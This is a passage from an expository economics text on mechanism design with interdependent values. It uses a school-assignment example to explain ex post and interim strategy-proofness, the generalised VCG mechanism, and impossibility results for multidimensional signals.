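must not be greater than zero. Each term is what she would gain, before payments, by reporting the next signal in the loop instead of her own, in the state that most favours the lie. Payments drop out because the loop ends where it started, so whatever they add at one step they take away at another. A rule is ESP-implementable if and only if it passes this test for every agent, every loop and every set of reports by the others.

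We can apply the test to the problem from the previous section, where the district wants to give agent 1 school a when her signal is 0.65 and school b when it is 0.60. With a signal of 0.60, she could gain as much as 0.35 by reporting 0.65, if agent 2's signal is 1. With a signal of 0.65, she could gain as much as 0.10 by reporting 0.60, if agent 2's signal is 0. The sum is 0.45, so the rule fails. In the private-value version, where her gain from a is her own signal minus 0.5, the corresponding maximum gains are 0.10 and −0.15, which sum to −0.05, so the rule passes.

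The interdependent test is so demanding because each term in the loop uses its own best case. Agent 2's signal cannot be both 1 and 0, but ESP fails if an agent is tempted under either value. Under private values there is only one case, so the test reduces to the cyclical monotonicity condition that Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987.

Feng and Wu also restate the test as a matching problem. Treat each of the agent's possible signals as a separate person, and ask whether swapping what these people receive could raise their total value, judging each person's change in the state that most favours it. The rule is implementable if no swap could. With private values, a designer can always repair a failing rule by rearranging which signals get which outcomes to maximise total value, but this may be impossible with interdependent values. If, at every signal, the agent might turn out to prefer any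 outcome to any other, every swap raises total value when judged this way, and only rules that ignore her report are implementable. So if a parent has seen so little that, whatever her signal, other parents' evidence could reverse her ranking of any two schools, the district cannot use her report to decide where her own child goes, even if it can charge fees.

### Are coarse signals a real escape?

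Feng and Wu attribute both Williams and Radner's impossibility result and a later, broader one for EPIC to the assumption that signals form a continuum. They are right as a matter of logic, but it is less clear whether this helps a real designer.

The result is sensitive to which signals are possible. The district in the three-signal example achieves full efficiency, but if we add 0.25 and 0.75 to the possible signals, all five become entangled and the district achieves nothing. This happens even if the two new signals occur once in a million cases, because ESP does not depend on probabilities.

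Asking parents to tick "bad", "mixed" or "good" instead of reporting a number does not solve the problem either, because it does not change what they know. A parent with a signal of 0.25 gains between −0.50 and 0 from school a. If b costs 0.25 more than a, she should choose a when the other parent's signal is above 0.5 and b when it is below, so no box is best for her in both cases.

Chung and Ely also point out that, even if agents have only finitely many possible signals, the version of VCG built for that case requires the designer to know exactly what those signals are. Designers use dominant strategies largely to avoid relying on such detailed knowledge. With two bidders, by contrast, a seller can run a second-price auction without knowing the set of signals, but the bidders then no longer have dominant strategies, as the previous section showed.

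Private tastes also fill the gaps between coarse signals. Suppose parents learn about school a only from an inspection with three grades, but each parent also cares how far the school is from home. Distance is private information and varies finely. Two parents with the same grade and slightly different distances have almost the same interval, so the district cannot treat them differently, even though each knows her own distance. In the three-signal example the intervals already touch, so even a tiny variation in distance makes the intervals for adjacent grades overlap, and the district cannot treat parents with different grades differently either.

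However, what dominant strategies can implement depends on the gap between signals, not on how many there are. Suppose evidence about a new school is always either clearly bad, between 0 and 0.2, or clearly good, between 0.8 and 1, with a hundred possible signals in each range. Whatever the other parent knows, a parent with bad evidence prefers b and a parent with good evidence prefers a, in each case by at least 0.05. The district can ask each parent to name a school, give each the school she named if they name different ones, and toss a coin if they name the same one. Naming the school that her own evidence favours is then a dominant strategy for each parent, and nobody pays anything. The district cannot distinguish a signal of 0.85 from one of 0.95, but it loses at most 0.10 by giving a to the wrong parent.

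Small departures from a coarse set of signals also cause only small losses. If a parent's signal is 0.52 and the district treats it as 0.5, she loses by this only when the other parent reports 1 and truly has a signal above 0.96, and then she misses a gain of at most 0.02. Exact dominance no longer holds, but few parents would bother to work out how to exploit the difference. A parent with a signal of 0.25 who has to choose at the price above may lose much more, up to 0.25 whichever option she chooses.

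So coarse signals offer a real way around the limits on dominant strategies when the evidence takes well-separated values, such as a test that finds oil or does not, and when tastes vary little or the designer can observe them. When evidence and tastes vary smoothly, as they probably do for most parents, coarse signals offer a way around those limits only because the model leaves out the signals in between.

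### Truth that is best on average

A designer facing finely varied signals can still offer dominant strategies of the weaker, interim kind. Feng and Wu show how, using the same two buyers for whom the second-price auction failed. The good is again worth θi + β(θj − 1/2) to buyer i, with independent, uniform signals, so her expected value is θi. Each buyer submits a bid between 0 and 1. Buyer i then wins with probability

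qi = 1/2 + (bi − bj)/2

and pays bi²/4 whether she wins or not. With bids of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the higher bidder wins nine times in ten.

Suppose buyer 1 bids Δ more than her expected value θ1. Her chance of winning rises by Δ/2 whatever buyer 2 does. The extra chance is worth θ1Δ/2 to her on average. Her payment rises by

(θ1 + Δ)²/4 − θ1²/4 = θ1Δ/2 + Δ²/4.

She is worse off by Δ²/4. If Δ is negative, so that she bids too little, the same calculation gives the same loss. Bidding her expected value is therefore best on average, whatever strategy buyer 2 uses.

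In the second-price auction, a rival's strategy could determine the states in which a higher bid won. In Feng and Wu's auction, a higher bid raises the chance of winning by the same amount in every state, so buyer 1 can value the extra wins at her ordinary average value for the good.

Winning can still be a sign that the object is poor. Suppose buyer 1's signal is 1/2, β is 0.4, and the rival is the one from the previous section, who bids 1 when her signal is at least 1/2 and just under 1/2 otherwise. If buyer 1 bids 1/2, she wins half the time when the object is poor and only a quarter of the time when it is good. But she can't change this by bidding differently. Her average profit is about 0.11 if she bids 1/2 and 0.05 if she bids zero, whereas in the second-price auction she did better to bid nothing.

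The feature that matters is *additive separability*. A buyer's chance of winning must take the form

qi = fi(own report) − gi(others' reports),

so that the effect of her own report does not depend on what the others say. Feng and Wu prove that, under some regularity conditions, an auction is ISP exactly when it has this form, a higher report never lowers a buyer's chance, and her payments follow from the rule up to a constant. For two buyers, truth-telling requires that a small increase in the bid cost the bid times the extra chance of winning that it brings. (Feng and Wu's slides instead give the payment as the area under fi. That is correct for the linear rule above, but if fi is bi²/2, the payment has to be bi³/3, and the slides' figure of bi³/6 would lead a buyer to bid twice her value when she can.)

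Additive separability also quickly shows why Williams and Radner's result holds. The efficient rule gives the good to the buyer with the higher signal. If buyer 1 raises her report from 0.4 to 0.6, her chance of winning goes from 0 to 1 when buyer 2 reports 0.5, but stays at 1 when buyer 2 reports 0.1. Because the effect of her report depends on buyer 2's, buyer 2 can choose the states in which her report matters, and buyer 1 has no report that is best against every strategy. This is true for any positive β, but when β is 0, it doesn't matter which states buyer 2 chooses.

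For any β below 1, Feng and Wu's auction achieves exactly half of the efficient rule's gain in expected value over a random draw. Under a random draw, the good's expected value to the buyer who gets it is 1/2. If the seller could always give the good to the buyer with the higher signal, that buyer's signal would average 2/3 and the other's 1/3, so the expected value would be 2/3 + β(1/3 − 1/2), or 1/2 + (1 − β)/6. In Feng and Wu's auction, the buyer with the higher signal wins with probability 1/2 plus half the difference in signals. The buyers' values differ by (1 − β)(θ1 − θ2), and (θ1 − θ2)² averages 1/6, so the expected value is 1/2 + (1 − β)/12.

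In their slides, Feng and Wu leave open which ISP auction is the most efficient. In this example, a cruder auction is more efficient than the linear one. Each buyer says only "high" or "low", and pays 1/4 if she says "high". A buyer who says "high" beats one who says "low", and if both say the same, the seller tosses a coin. Saying "high" raises a buyer's chance of winning by 1/2 whatever her rival says, so on average it is worth the 1/4 charge exactly when her signal is at least 1/2.

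| Rule | Expected value of the good | If β = 0.5 | Share of the efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Linear ISP auction | 1/2 + (1 − β)/12 | 0.542 | 1/2 |
| "High" or "low" | 1/2 + (1 − β)/8 | 0.563 | 3/4 |
| Highest signal wins | 1/2 + (1 − β)/6 | 0.583 | 1 |

No additively separable rule that always sells the good can secure more than three quarters. A buyer's chance of getting the good must stay between 0 and 1, so the largest effect of her own report and the largest effect of her rival's cannot add up to more than 1. The linear rule spreads this limited effect evenly over all signals. The cruder rule concentrates it in the middle, where it best separates high signals from low ones, but assigns the good by coin toss when both buyers' signals are on the same side of the middle.

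In the school example with continuous signals, the crude rule needs no payments, because a parent's expected gain from a is her signal minus 0.5. The rule amounts to letting each parent name the school she prefers on her own evidence and tossing a coin if they name the same one. Its average gain over a random assignment is 0.0625, compared with 0.083 for the efficient rule and zero for an ESP mechanism.

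In practice, the linear auction's incentives are weak. A buyer who bids 0.8 when her value is 0.6 loses only 0.01 on average, so a careless or stubborn bidder has little reason to correct her bid. Both auctions also require buyers to estimate what the good is worth to them on average, for which they need some idea of what others are likely to know.

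## What can payments achieve if truth need only be best against truthful others?

In the two-buyer auction, interim strategy-proof mechanisms achieved at most three quarters of the efficient gain. A district that requires only ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) can achieve all of it, even when signals vary finely, if it can use payments and single crossing holds.

### Paying the value at the lowest winning signal

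The district assigns the schools efficiently according to the reports. It charges whoever gets school a her own value for it at the lowest signal with which she would still have won it. In the running example, agent 1 gets a when s1 is above s2, so her lowest winning signal is s2, and the formula gives the corrected price met earlier:

u1(s2, s2) = s2 + 0.5·s2 − 0.75 = 1.5·s2 − 0.75.

Agent 2's price for a is 1.5·s1 − 0.75, and b is free. Under private values, the formula gives the ordinary VCG price, so economists call this rule the generalised VCG mechanism or generalised Vickrey auction. Versions appear in Crémer and McLean (1985), Maskin (1992) and Ausubel (1999).

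To see that the rule is EPIC, suppose agent 2 is truthful and subtract the price from what a is worth to agent 1:

(s1 + 0.5·s2 − 0.75) − (1.5·s2 − 0.75) = s1 − s2.

If she reports truthfully, she gets object a exactly when her signal is the higher one, which is also exactly when she gains from buying it. Her report cannot change the price, so she cannot do better by lying.

Che and colleagues give the general proof for two agents and two objects. The proof fixes agent 2's signal and defines σ as the signal of agent 1 at which both agents gain equally from a. By single crossing, agent 1's gain from a exceeds agent 2's above σ and is smaller below it, so the efficient rule gives agent 1 a above σ and b below. Agent 1's gain also rises with her own signal and equals the price at σ, so she wants to buy a above σ but not below it.

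The district has little choice about the price. If it charged more than u1(σ, s2), a parent with a signal just above σ would rather have b, and if it charged less, a parent just below σ would claim a higher signal. It can only add to each parent's bill an amount that depends solely on the other parent's report, which leaves incentives unchanged. This is useful when a is the worse school. At (0.2, 0.1), the formula gives agent 1 school a at a price of −0.60, so the district pays her 0.60 to accept a school that is worth 0.50 less to her than b. If the district also charges each parent 0.75 minus 1.5 times the other's signal, whenever that is positive, whichever school she gets, then agent 1 takes a and pays nothing, while agent 2 pays 0.45 for b, which she values 0.55 more than a.

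### What goes wrong without single crossing

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the role of single crossing with two wildcatters who want to drill on the same tract. Oil sells at 4 a unit. Wildcatter 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, and wildcatter 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. Only wildcatter 1 has tested the ground, and she knows that it holds s1 units. The rights are worth 2·s1 − 1 to her and 3·s1 − 2 to her rival. She should drill if s1 is between 1/2 and 1, and her rival should drill if it is above 1, because a lower cost per unit matters more in a large field. Single crossing fails because her signal moves her rival's value more than her own.

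Suppose the field might hold 0.8 units or 1.2. With 1.2 units, the rights are worth 1.4 to wildcatter 1, so she will report the larger field and give up the rights only if she receives at least 1.4. With 0.8 units, the rights are worth only 0.6 to her, so any reward above 0.6 would lead her to claim 1.2. No reward can be both at least 1.4 and at most 0.6. The conflict arises because a larger field makes the rights worth more to her, while efficiency requires that she not get them. The same problem would arise in the school example if each parent gave the other's evidence more weight than her own.

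Dasgupta and Maskin's argument assumes that only the driller can measure the oil afterwards. It also assumes independent signals, since correlated ones give the seller other ways to get truthful reports.

### Auctions that ask less of the designer

As described, the rule requires the district to know how each parent's values depend on both signals. With two bidders, the district does not need this knowledge if it holds an ordinary second-price auction. Each parent bids what *a* would be worth to her if the other's signal equalled her own, which is 1.5·s − 0.75 for a parent with signal s. The parent with the higher signal wins and pays the other's bid, as in the generalised VCG mechanism. Maskin proved in 1992 that these bids form an efficient equilibrium.

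With a third bidder, the second-price auction can pick the wrong winner. In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, one good is worth s1 + s2/2 + s3/4 to buyer 1, s2 + s1/4 + s3/2 to buyer 2 and s3 to buyer 3. When s1 and s2 are both 1, the good should go to buyer 1 if s3 is slightly below 1 and to buyer 2 if it is slightly above. Neither buyer 1 nor buyer 2 knows s3, so their bids cannot depend on it.

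Dasgupta and Maskin let each buyer bid a schedule stating what she would pay for each value the others might have. In the school example with signals of 0.9 and 0.8, agent 1 knows that her gain from a is 0.30 plus half of agent 2's gain, whatever agent 2 knows. Agent 2's schedule is 0.225 plus half of agent 1's gain. The only pair of gains consistent with both schedules is 0.55 and 0.50, the true gains, so the district finds them without seeing a signal or a formula. It gives a to agent 1. The price is the gain at which she would only have tied, given agent 2's schedule. That gain is 0.45, since 0.225 plus half of 0.45 is 0.45, and it matches 1.5·0.8 − 0.75.

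The parents still have to know how their values are linked. Dasgupta and Maskin reply that a bidder who has no idea how they are linked can submit a single number and do about as well as she would in a second-price auction.

In *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, Perry and Reny (1999) build on Maskin's two-bidder result to design an auction for many identical units. They split the sale into single-unit auctions between pairs of bidders, with two rounds of bidding.

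### What a false report can do

None of this protects a truthful agent from a liar, as the earlier examples of misreporting showed. If agent 1's signal is 0.65 and agent 2 reports 0.6 instead of 0.2, agent 1 pays 0.15 for school a, which is worth no more to her than b. If agent 2 had told the truth, agent 1 would have received 0.45 for taking a, so the lie costs her 0.60.

The lie does not hurt agent 2 in this case, because she gets b for free either way. But if agent 1's signal had been 0.4, the lie would have given agent 2 a school worth 0.35 less to her than b, with only 0.15 in return. If all of agent 1's possible signals are equally likely, the lie lowers agent 2's expected payoff by 0.08. Under EPIC, agent 2 therefore has no reason to lie, but a parent who misreads her own evidence or bears a grudge can still do agent 1 a good deal of harm.

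### Does EPIC protect against wrong beliefs?

In return, agents need no opinion about how likely each other's signals are. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that the same bids remain an equilibrium in their auction whatever the distribution of signals.

Economists had been imposing demanding requirements such as EPIC because they seemed robust, an approach Bergemann and Morris call somewhat ad hoc. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, they seek a deeper justification by asking whether a designer who does not know what agents believe about one another would have to impose EPIC anyway. They find that he often would.

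Suppose a mechanism delivers the efficient assignment in equilibrium whatever the agents believe. Agent 1 might be certain that s2 is 0.6. Her average over agent 2's signals then has only one term, so Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) for her is the EPIC condition at s2 = 0.6. She could instead be certain of any other value, so the EPIC condition must hold at every value of s2.

Letting payments also depend on what agents say they believe does not solve the problem, because agents with different signals can hold the same beliefs, and the mechanism must still tell them apart. The 2004 version of *Robust Mechanism Design* shows that when agents can make payments, the incentive constraints reduce to telling such agents apart.

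The equivalence holds when the designer wants one particular assignment for each set of signals, or when values are in money and payments are unrestricted. It can fail if payments must balance, so that whatever one agent pays goes to other agents.

A seller who wants revenue, by contrast, does not mind which assignment results. Yamashita and Zhu (2021), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, ask whether he too should use only EPIC mechanisms. In one of their examples, the seller can copy the good at no cost, as with software, and buyer 1's value depends on both buyers' signals as follows.

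| Buyer 1's signal | Value if buyer 2's signal is 0 | Value if buyer 2's signal is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

All six combinations are equally likely. The best EPIC mechanism offers buyer 1 a price of 2 in either column. She always buys when her signal is 2, and the seller cannot charge her more, because if she knew buyer 2's signal she could report whichever lower signal lets her buy at 2 in that column.

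But she does not know buyer 2's signal. If she thinks the columns equally likely, posing as signal 0 gets her the software only half the time, for an average profit of 0.50. She would do better to pay 2.29 and get it for certain, for a profit of 0.71. Yamashita and Zhu therefore have the seller ask a buyer with signal 2 for her probability y that buyer 2's signal is 0. He charges her 3 − y/D in the first column and 3 − (1 − y)/D in the second, where D is the square root of y² + (1 − y)². At y = 0.9 she pays about 2.01 or 2.89. Reporting y honestly gives her the lowest expected price. Unless she is certain of the column, both prices are above 2 and the seller earns more than under EPIC.

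The trick depends on what Yamashita and Zhu call *ordinal interdependence*. Signal 0 means a higher value than signal 1 in the first column and a lower one in the second. If the signals rank the same way whatever the other buyers know, the interdependence is only *cardinal*. In that case, and under a regularity condition on the distribution of signals, Yamashita and Zhu prove that agents could hold beliefs under which no mechanism earns more revenue than the best EPIC one. This extends a result that Chung and Ely proved for private values in 2007. The school example is cardinal, because better evidence about a always makes it worth more. Ordinal interdependence typically arises when an agent's information has several parts, such as news about quality and a private taste.

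Some objections to EPIC rely on betting. Tilman Börgers showed in 2017 that a seller can sometimes do better, and never worse, by arranging side bets between agents whose beliefs conflict, but the seller's profit from these bets comes partly from other people's mistakes. Yamashita and Zhu's improvement is harder to dismiss because it also works when everyone's beliefs are correct. However, it concerns revenue, so it does not weaken Bergemann and Morris's case for EPIC as a way to achieve the efficient assignment.

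### Bad equilibria and how to rule them out

Truth-telling is one of very many equilibria of the generalised VCG mechanism, and Chung and Ely show that most of the others are inefficient. Their construction also works in the school example. Suppose each parent reports truthfully when their signal is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Inside that range, agent 1 reports (0.6 + 0.5·s1)/1.5, which is too high, and agent 2 reports (0.4 + 0.5·s2)/1.5, which is too low.

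Suppose agents 1 and 2 have signals of 0.45 and 0.55 but report 0.55 and 0.45. Agent 1 then gets a, although agent 2 should have it. Neither regrets her report, even after learning both signals and both reports, because agent 1 receives 0.075 for taking a school worth 0.025 less to her than b, and agent 2 would have to pay 0.075 to gain 0.025 by getting a. If the agents behave like this over the whole range of signals from 0 to 1, agent 1 gets a whatever the evidence.

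Private-value auctions also have inefficient equilibria, but only ones in which some bidder uses a dominated strategy, which a sensible bidder would avoid. Here, if the range is narrow enough, no bidder uses a dominated strategy in the inefficient equilibria.

Chung and Ely's remedy is to let the agents reason about each other. They call a report dominated, for an agent with a given signal, if some other report does at least as well whatever the other agent's signal and strategy, and better in at least one case. They remove dominated reports, then those that become dominated once the other agent has fewer strategies left, and so on, without anyone needing to know a probability.

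For a parent with a signal of 0.65, the value of school a minus the value of school b is between −0.10 and 0.40. If she reported above 0.77, she could win a at a price above 0.40, and if she reported below 0.43, she could lose it at a price below −0.10. The first round therefore removes both kinds of report.

In the second round, our parent can infer something about the other parent's signal from the price of a, as described earlier. Suppose the other parent reports 0.5, which makes the price of a zero. A parent with a signal below 0.25 would never report as much as 0.5, because she could only lose money on a at that price. So the other parent's signal is at least 0.25, and a is worth at least 0.025 more than b to our parent. She should make sure she wins against such a report, which rules out reporting below 0.5 herself. Repeating the argument at other prices raises the limit to 0.53. The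 limits then tighten as follows.

| Round | Reports left for a parent with signal 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.64 to 0.66 |

In the limit, only truthful reporting survives. The bad equilibrium above, in which a parent with a signal of 0.45 reports 0.55, survives two rounds and is eliminated in the third. Equilibria with a narrower range of misreporting last longer but do less damage. Six rounds of this reasoning would be a lot to expect of parents choosing a school, but somewhat more reasonable to expect of telecoms firms with auction consultants.

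Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders the procedure always leads to an efficient outcome if values are continuous, rise with every signal and satisfy single crossing. The result covers one good or any number of identical goods. Because the order of elimination can matter when agents have infinitely many strategies, Chung and Ely add a technical condition called vigilance, which prevents a strategy from surviving forever despite being dominated in round after round.

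With three or more bidders, single crossing is not enough to ensure that elimination leads to truth-telling. Chung and Ely study a symmetric case with n bidders, in which a bidder's value is a times her own signal plus the sum of everyone else's. Truth-telling is an efficient ex post equilibrium whenever a is at least 1, but elimination leads to it only if a is greater than n − 1, the combined weight of the other bidders' signals.

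The weights in the school example are exactly at this boundary. Three parents compete for one place, and each gives half weight to each of the others' evidence, so the others' evidence together counts as much as her own. A parent with a signal of 0.6 might report anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and no number of rounds will narrow that range, because each report in it is best against some combination of the others' signals and surviving strategies.

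A different kind of auction might still succeed, because the revelation principle does not hold for this elimination procedure. Chung and Ely give an example with two agents, each of whom has signal A or B. If they can report only A or B, elimination never leads to the truth. Now suppose each can also send a third message, C. In the first round, C dominates the lie for each signal, and once the lies are eliminated, the truth dominates C. Agents in a direct mechanism can report only signals, so Chung and Ely's result for three or more bidders rules out only direct mechanisms. They leave open whether some other set of messages could make elimination lead to the truth in an auction where a is n − 1 or less.

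## What goes wrong when each agent's information has several dimensions?

The generalised VCG mechanism requires each agent's signal to be a single number. This assumption is natural when there is one object and agents differ only in how promising they think it is, but much less so when there are different objects, because an agent may know something separate about each. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that firms' information in the European sale of mobile licences had several dimensions, partly because many types of licence were on sale.

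Even with one object, an agent may know both her own taste and something that affects how others value the object. An example is the parents who know how far school a is from home and have also seen evidence about its quality. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) gives a similar example of a buyer who has one estimate of an object's value to everyone and another of its special value to himself.

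We can't apply the standard results for single-number signals just by coding two numbers as one, for instance by interleaving their digits. As Bikhchandani points out, the agents' values would jump up and down as the combined number rose, while those results assume that values rise with the signal or at least vary continuously.

### Same preferences, different right answers

Split each parent's signal in the running example into a taste for school a, called p, and evidence about school a, called c. Each is a number between 0 and 1. The gains from a over b are now

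u1 = p1 + c1 + 0.5·c2 − 1.25

u2 = p2 + c2 + 0.5·c1 − 1.25

As before, each parent gives the other's evidence half weight, but the other's taste does not affect her valuation. School a should go to agent 1 when u1 is greater than u2, that is, when p1 + 0.5·c1 is greater than p2 + 0.5·c2.

So agent 1's preferences depend on p1 + c1, but the efficient assignment depends on p1 + 0.5·c1. Her evidence c1 has half the weight in the second sum because good news about object a also raises its value to agent 2. Suppose agent 2 has taste 0.4 and evidence 0.7, and consider four possible signals for agent 1.

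| Agent 1's taste and evidence | u1 | u2 | Who should get a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.10 | −0.05 | Agent 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.25 | Agent 2 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.20 | −0.05 | Agent 1 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.25 | Agent 2 |

Agent 1's price for a cannot depend on her own report, and agent 2's report is the same in all four rows, so the price must be the same in all four. In the first two rows, agent 1 gains 0.10 from a. She must be willing to buy it in the first row, so the price can be at most 0.10, and to go without it in the second, so the price must be at least 0.10. By the same reasoning, the last two rows require a price of exactly 0.20. No payments therefore make the efficient rule ex post incentive compatible (EPIC). Zik's *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities* gives this argument for a single buyer.

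Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem, published in 2001, is stronger. If signals are independent, efficiency generally fails even under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC). To see why, let q be the chance of getting a that a particular report brings agent 1, averaged over agent 2's signals. Her average payoff from that report is

(p1 + c1)·q + K,

where K depends on the report but not on her true signal. A parent with signal (0.8, 0.2) and a parent with signal (0.2, 0.8) therefore get the same payoff from every report. The district can give them different chances of a only if both are exactly indifferent between two reports. That can happen only at exceptional values of p1 + c1, because a slightly higher sum would make the report with the higher chance strictly better. Efficiency requires different chances at nearly every value. If tastes and evidence are all independent and uniform, the first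 parent should get a 65% of the time and the second 35%.

Independence matters because both parents then have the same beliefs about agent 2. If signals were correlated, their beliefs could differ, and the district might be able to use payments to tell them apart, as a later section explains.

Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficiency cannot be achieved even if agents give each other's evidence very little weight. But the loss may be small. In the school example, the best BIC rule gives a to the parent with the higher p + c. If agent 1 wins, she pays p2 + 1.5·c2 − 1.25, which is what a would be worth to her if her p + c only equalled agent 2's. This rule is also EPIC, and with uniform signals it achieves 94% of the efficient rule's gain over a random draw. The figure would be 70% if each parent gave the other's evidence full weight, because the efficient rule would then depend on tastes alone,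 which p + c tracks less closely.

Replacing two numbers by their sum works here because each parent faces only two outcomes, a or b. With three schools, a parent's preferences depend on at least two comparisons. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain that the designer can then no longer tell in advance which signals to merge, and they describe finding the best mechanism in such cases as difficult.

Zik's own solution is to start the mechanism before agents know everything. In his example, a government considers selling a plant to a company that would then have a monopoly. The company can run one test that reveals its cost per unit and another that reveals its fixed cost. If it has run both tests before the sale begins, efficiency is impossible, because the cost per unit also affects consumers. Instead, the government lets the company run the first test, then sells it an option to buy the plant at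 a stated price, charging a larger fee for a lower price. The company then runs the second test and decides whether to buy. A company with a low cost per unit pays the larger fee to get a lower price, so the government can separate companies that would earn the same profit but affect consumers differently.

The first test must give the buyer the signal that has more weight, relative to the other signal, in total welfare than in the buyer's own value. In the school example that signal is taste, so a district might approach parents when they know the journey but have not yet visited the school.

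### Separate news about each object

The same problem can arise when nobody has a private taste. Suppose agent 1 has evidence x1 about school a and y1 about school b, and agent 2 has evidence x2 about a and y2 about b. School a is worth x1 + α·x2 to agent 1 and x2 + α·x1 to agent 2. School b is worth y1 + β·y2 to agent 1 and y2 + β·y1 to agent 2. Here α and β are the weights each agent gives the other's evidence about a and b, respectively.

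Agent 1's preference between the schools depends on her own evidence only through x1 − y1. Adding up both parents' values, however, we find that a should go to agent 1 when

(1 − α)·x1 − (1 − β)·y1

is greater than the same expression for agent 2. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare what they call rates of information substitution. Here, the rate is the amount of good news about b that cancels out one unit of good news about a. For agent 1's own preferences, the rate is 1. For the sum of values, it is (1 − α)/(1 − β). Efficiency requires the two rates to be equal, so α must equal β.

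Suppose instead that a is new and parents learn about it from each other, so α is 0.5. School b has been open for decades, and β is zero. The signals (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7) then give agent 1 the same preferences, because x1 − y1 is 0.2 in both cases. But the expression above is 0.05 for the first signal and −0.25 for the second. If the expression is −0.10 for agent 2, agent 1 should get a in the first case and b in the second.

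In Jehiel and Moldovanu's terms, efficiency fails *generically*, meaning that the coefficients for which it succeeds form a set of measure zero. If α and β were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they were exactly equal would be zero. Some exceptions are still important, including private values and symmetric cases in which each signal affects everyone equally. When each agent's signal is a single number, the corresponding condition is an inequality, like single crossing, so it usually still holds after small changes in the coefficients.

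Selling several objects does not always cause this conflict. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider two bidders who can each win two objects, have separate evidence about each, and value the pair at the sum of its parts. If single crossing holds for each object, the seller can hold a separate second-price auction for each. Each auction then involves one number per bidder, and the outcome is efficient. An assignment problem doesn't separate like this, because a parent who takes a place in a must give up the place in b.

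### Giving up efficiency is not enough

*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that in generic settings with payments, interdependent values and multidimensional signals, the only deterministic (lottery-free) rules that are EPIC are constant, meaning that they choose the same outcome whatever the agents report. In these settings, even a designer willing to accept inefficiency cannot find a deterministic rule that responds to what agents know and is robust to their beliefs.

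The 2001 theorem concerns only efficient rules, but it applies even under BIC and needs just one agent whose signal has several dimensions. The 2006 theorem covers every deterministic rule, but it applies only under EPIC and needs at least two such agents.

The proof is easiest to see with two agents and two outcomes. Each agent effectively faces a price, which depends only on the other agent's report, for having one outcome rather than the other. Since the mechanism can choose only one outcome, both agents must want the same one at their own prices. If the prices vary smoothly, agent 2 must therefore be indifferent whenever agent 1 is.

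If agent 1's evidence gets a little better and her taste a little worse, so that she stays indifferent, agent 2 must stay indifferent too. So the rate at which agent 1's evidence makes up for her taste must be the same for both agents, after allowing for the change in agent 2's price. The designer can choose how that price depends on agent 1's report but cannot adjust it to agent 2's own signal, so a single price formula has to work for every signal agent 2 might have at the boundary between the two outcomes.

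In the taste-and-evidence example, the rule based on p + c is EPIC because a unit of evidence always adds as much to agent 1's value as a unit of taste does, whatever agent 2 knows, and always adds half a unit to agent 2's value. The theorem does not apply to this example because values are *additively separable*, meaning that what one agent knows never changes how much another agent's information counts.

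Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, apply the theorem to a case that is not separable. One object is worth p1 + c1·c2 to agent 1 and p2 + c1·c2 to agent 2, and one of them must get it. Suppose c1 rises by a small amount d while p1 falls by c2·d, so that agent 1 stays indifferent. The object's value to agent 2 rises by c2·d, so her price must rise by c2·d as well. Only one kind of price does this for every c2 in a range: it must fall by one unit for each unit that p1 rises, and must not depend on c1. But then a rise in p1 would make agent 1 more eager for the object and also make it cheaper for agent 2. On one side of the boundary both agents would want it, and on the other side neither would. The designer is left with giving the object to the same agent every time. (The full theorem also covers prices that jump.)

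"Generic" has a broader meaning in the 2006 theorem, because the exceptions form a negligible set among all possible value functions, not just among the coefficients of a linear formula. Jehiel and Moldovanu illustrate this using a family of two-agent examples with eight coefficients, in which a non-constant rule can be EPIC only if the product of two particular coefficients equals the product of two others.

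In the example with one object, an ordinary auction can still leave buyers with no regrets once they see the bids. Jehiel and colleagues assume independent, uniform signals and find an equilibrium of the second-price auction in which a buyer bids p + c/2 when this is between 0.5 and 1. A buyer with signals (0.6, 0.4) bids 0.8. If she beats a bid of 0.7, she can infer that her rival's c averages 0.5, so the object is worth 0.8 to her on average and she is happy to pay 0.7. She would regret winning if she also learned that her rival's c was 0.1, because the object would then be worth only 0.64 to her. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced this intermediate standard, *posterior implementation*, in 1987. It rules out regret once the bids are public, but not once the signals are. This makes the theorem less discouraging for auctioneers, because bidders normally see bids and not signals.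 However, the bids are an equilibrium only for a particular distribution of signals, so the auction lacks the robustness to beliefs that EPIC was meant to provide.

### Leaving the object unsold

Bikhchandani replied that the 2006 theorem leaves out most auctions. The theorem assumes that for every pair of outcomes, at least two agents care which one the mechanism chooses. Suppose a seller has one object and two buyers, and may keep the object. Buyer 2 does not care whether buyer 1 gets it or the seller keeps it. Only buyer 1 cares which of those two outcomes occurs, so no one else's rate of substitution has to match hers at the boundary between them.

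This makes non-constant EPIC mechanisms possible, and Bikhchandani constructs one. The construction requires a version of single crossing that covers signals with several dimensions. To set buyer 1's price, the seller takes buyer 2's reported signal as given and groups buyer 1's possible signals into curves along which her value for the object is constant. On each curve, he finds the highest value that the object could have for buyer 2. On the *pivotal* curve, that highest value equals buyer 1's own value, and this value is her price. She gets the object if she values it above the price. The seller sets buyer 2's price in the same way from buyer 1's report.

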